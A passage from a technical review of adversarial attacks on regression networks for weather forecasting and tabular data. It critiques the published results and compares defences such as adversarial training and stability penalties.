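Arif and colleagues then restricted the attack to temperature in one test and to South America in another. They added penalties for extreme values and abrupt changes in the weather maps. These restrictions make the attack harder to notice, and the published maps still show large changes in the forecast. As the formulas are written, though, the penalties apply to the values in the altered maps, not to how far those values differ from the originals. A starting temperature could rise from 10 to 25 °C without a penalty if 25 °C is within the normal range and the map remains smooth.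 The published maps also don't show an average error, so they can't be compared with the figures for GenCast.

As a contrast, they cite an earlier test in which FourCastNet's developers added Gaussian noise to the starting state. The average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original one. This is weaker evidence of insensitivity to noise than it appears, because sensitivity should be measured by how far each individual forecast moved. If the noise had made half of the forecasts 5 degrees warmer and the other half 5 degrees colder, the average would not have changed.

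*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) uses a better noise control. This control takes the best of several random Gaussian perturbations, meaning the one whose forecast comes closest to the attacker's target, so it gets several tries, just as a gradient attack gets several steps. The tests used a network that forecasts rain and temperature at 1,320 places in North America from data for recent days. The attacker has white-box access and wants to change the forecast in one area, such as the rain in Iowa, without changing it elsewhere.

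Existing gradient attacks could reach the target but left visible traces far from Iowa on the input maps. They also disturbed the spatial correlation, the tendency of neighbouring places to have similar weather. To avoid this, Deng and colleagues used a wavelet transform to split the data into slow and fast variations. For two neighbouring values x₁ and x₂, the slow part is (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the fast part is (x₁ − x₂)/√2. For rainfall of 10 and 12 millimetres, adding 0.5 to the fast part changes the values to 10.35 and 11.65 and keeps the total at 22.

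Their attack allows larger changes in the fast parts than in the slow ones. They report that it reached its targets about as well as existing attacks while keeping the input closer to the original and its correlations more realistic. This matters for the claim that attacks on weather networks are hard to detect, because checking correlations would catch some attacks that a variance test misses. The result also suggests that such a check wouldn't catch an attacker who plans for it.

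### House prices, ship turbines and malware

Tabular data sets usually have far fewer inputs than images or weather grids. Nguyen and Raff trained small networks with one hidden layer on five public data sets, one of which has two targets. Their white-box attack took 10 gradient steps and could change each normalised input by up to 0.1. The table shows the mean squared error before and after the attack, averaged over six training runs.

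| Target | Inputs | No attack | Under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price (thousands of dollars) | 13 | 14.7 | 48.9 | 3.3 |
| Wear of a ship's compressor | 16 | 0.000338 | 0.0173 | 51 |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | 16 | 0.000139 | 0.0132 | 95 |
| Number of murders | 101 | 1,840 | 2,010 | 1.09 |
| Position of a CT slice in the body | 384 | 94.1 | 522 | 5.5 |
| Malware risk score | 482 | 0.067 | 0.322 | 4.8 |

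The damage doesn't follow the number of inputs. The two ship networks have only 16 inputs and the highest ratios. The murder network has 101 inputs and showed the weakest effect of the six, with its typical error rising only from 43 to 45. The ship ratios are probably high because the data come from a simulator. The relationship is regular enough for the networks to learn it almost perfectly, so even a moderate shift is large compared with the original error.

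The malware result is easier to judge, because the correct score always lies between 0 and 1. The attack raised the network's typical error from 0.26 to 0.57. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, so the network under attack did worse than that constant guess.

A single gradient step raised the error nearly as much as ten steps did. For house prices, the mean squared error was 48.3 after one step and 48.9 after ten. These small networks are apparently close to linear within the perturbation budget, unlike the driving networks, where a single step produced very little of the steering error that an attack could cause.

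Nguyen and Raff also asked whether attackers exploit inputs with few similar examples in the training data. They found no consistent relationship between an input's distance from its nearest neighbour and the damage an attack caused. In the ship data, the most successful attacks occurred only at inputs with close neighbours. More training data of the same kind may therefore not remove the weakness.

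Some of these changes are impossible in practice. The inputs for the CT slices are two histograms, which record where bone and air appear in the image. An attacker who changes 384 histogram values independently may produce a combination that no image could have. For the malware score, the attacker would have to write a program that matches the altered numbers and still does its job. The figures show how sensitive the networks are, but a real attacker under these constraints would probably do less damage.

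Unlike Nguyen and Raff, Gupta and colleagues compared their Jacobian attack with random perturbations, and they report that the attack did better on public and industrial tables. This supports the view that the direction of a perturbation matters for tables as well as for images with thousands of pixels. Attacking only chosen inputs also helps an engineer identify which sensors most need protection.

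### False statements about houses and wine

For some tabular data, the obvious attacker is the person who supplies it. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, imagine the owner of a house 4 kilometres from a station who understates the distance to get a higher valuation. The house doesn't change, so the correct price stays the same and the original-target error is the right measure. But the false distance will also mislead a valuation model that responds correctly to distance, so a successful lie doesn't show that the model has learned the wrong function.

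Benfield and colleagues tested this on 4,898 wines with 11 measured features each and 414 houses with 6 each. The model was ordinary linear regression, so the results are not direct evidence about deep networks. The attacker knew the model's weights, altered a tenth of the test rows, and tried to raise the model's prediction for each altered row to two standard deviations above the correct value. The study has no random-noise control and reports prediction errors only in graphs.

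To keep the lies plausible, the attacker had to ensure that the cosine similarity between the false and the true row stayed above a threshold, which varied between 0.8 and 1. This limit still allows large lies if the attacker exaggerates every entry in proportion, because cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. For example, multiplying every entry in the true row by 1.6 leaves the similarity at exactly 1, but in a linear model without a constant term, like this one, it raises the prediction by 60%.

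They also measured how much the attacker changed each property. Chlorides in wine and the longitude of a house changed little, and the researchers conclude that these are especially vulnerable because a small change is enough. For a linear model, the opposite seems more natural. An attacker gains most by changing the inputs with the largest weights, so an input that hardly changes may have little effect on the prediction. The distance to the nearest station changed most, and a seller who wanted a higher price would be expected to lie about it. That may be the most useful lie, but it may also be the easiest to expose, because a buyer can check the distance on a map.

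### What defences recover and what they cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs instead of clean ones. For regression it minimises the average over the training data of

max ‖f(x+η) − y‖² over all η within the budget.

At each training step, an attack such as projected gradient descent looks for the worst η for the current network, and the weights then change to reduce the resulting error. For a linear network with one output and an ℓ∞ budget, the inner maximum has a simple formula:

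( |w·x − y| + ε · Σ|wᵢ| )².

The second term penalises large weights, which can reduce accuracy on clean data. Suppose a network can estimate y from one good sensor, with a typical error of 0.3, or from 100 weak sensors that each record 0.1y plus noise of 0.1. If the network gives each weak sensor a weight of 0.1, their noise largely cancels and the typical error is 0.1, so ordinary training produces a network that relies on the weak sensors. But if an attacker can change every reading by 0.1, the estimate from the weak sensors moves by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, compared with 0.1 for the good sensor.

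| Network uses | Typical error, no attack | Typical error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weak sensors | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| One good sensor | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Of these two networks, adversarial training would produce the one with the good sensor. This would cut the error under attack by almost two thirds but triple the error on clean data. If the network with the good sensor were also the more accurate one on clean data, the defence would not reduce accuracy there. How much accuracy is lost to a defence therefore depends on the data.

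Balli and colleagues trained their CT network against new attacks generated throughout training. The success rate of the many-step attack on the score fell from about 50% to 7%, or to 13% when they also trained against attacks on the position, and the network didn't get worse at finding the cylinders. The task is favourable, though, because every image shows the same kind of test object with at most one cylinder. The remaining success rates may also understate the network's vulnerability, because the attack already seemed weak against the undefended network.

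Nguyen and Raff did not try adversarial training. Their numerical-stability defence is the penalty with an allowance based on the nearest neighbour. It measures the change in the output at 100 random points around each training example, so it needs no attack during training. Its drawback, as with denoising training, is that it controls the average sensitivity more directly than the worst case.

The next table shows the mean squared error with this defence and the change from the undefended networks.

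| Target | No attack | Change | Under attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price | 14.8 | +1% | 25.0 | −49% |
| Compressor wear | 0.000307 | −9% | 0.0118 | −32% |
| Turbine wear | 0.000162 | +17% | 0.0127 | −4% |
| Number of murders | 252 | −86% | 287 | −86% |
| CT slice position | 145 | +54% | 321 | −39% |
| Malware risk score | 0.0624 | −7% | 0.251 | −22% |

The defence worked most clearly on house prices, where it halved the error under attack with almost no downside. On the CT slices, it involved a real trade-off. For turbine wear, it made no measurable difference, because the improvement was far smaller than the variation in error under attack between training runs.

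The murder network's sevenfold improvement under attack, an apparent success that the researchers cite as the defence's greatest, has little to do with resisting attacks. The error without an attack also fell sevenfold. The undefended network was a poor one, and the penalty seems to have made it fit the data better. The attack increased the mean squared error by 9% without the defence and by 14% with it.

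Nguyen and Raff tested two other defences, a penalty on the gradient and a loss that gives less weight to large errors. The gradient penalty was the best defence for the malware score, reducing the error under attack to 0.157. Combining all three defences lowered the error under attack for CT slices further, to 270. For the malware score, the combination gave an error of 0.194 under attack but raised the error without an attack from 0.067 to 0.181. Nguyen and Raff chose the strength of each defence to minimise the error under the same kind of attack used in the test, so a different attack might do more damage.

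Another approach limits how much information about the input the network keeps in its internal representation. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* reports that its method has smaller errors under one-step and many-step attacks than other methods of this type.

Training a model against too strong an attacker can cancel the benefit. Benfield and colleagues trained their linear model on ordinary data plus some rows that a simulated attacker could alter in response to the model's weights. The error on the partly falsified test data was lowest with one such row for the wine data and two for the housing data. With many more rows, it generally rose back to about the level of ordinary linear regression. Only a tenth of the test rows were falsified, and models trained with many alterable rows made larger errors on the rest.

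Adversarial training has to run an attack for every batch of training data, which may make it impractical for weather networks. Imgrund and colleagues used 50 optimisation steps for each forecast they attacked. They expect adversarial training to need too much computation for the largest forecasting systems, or to make them less accurate than traditional models. They also suggest using only trusted data sources and checking extreme forecasts against a physical model. Such checks would expose some invented storms, but they wouldn't help when an attack hides a real one, because a forecast of calm weather wouldn't prompt a check.
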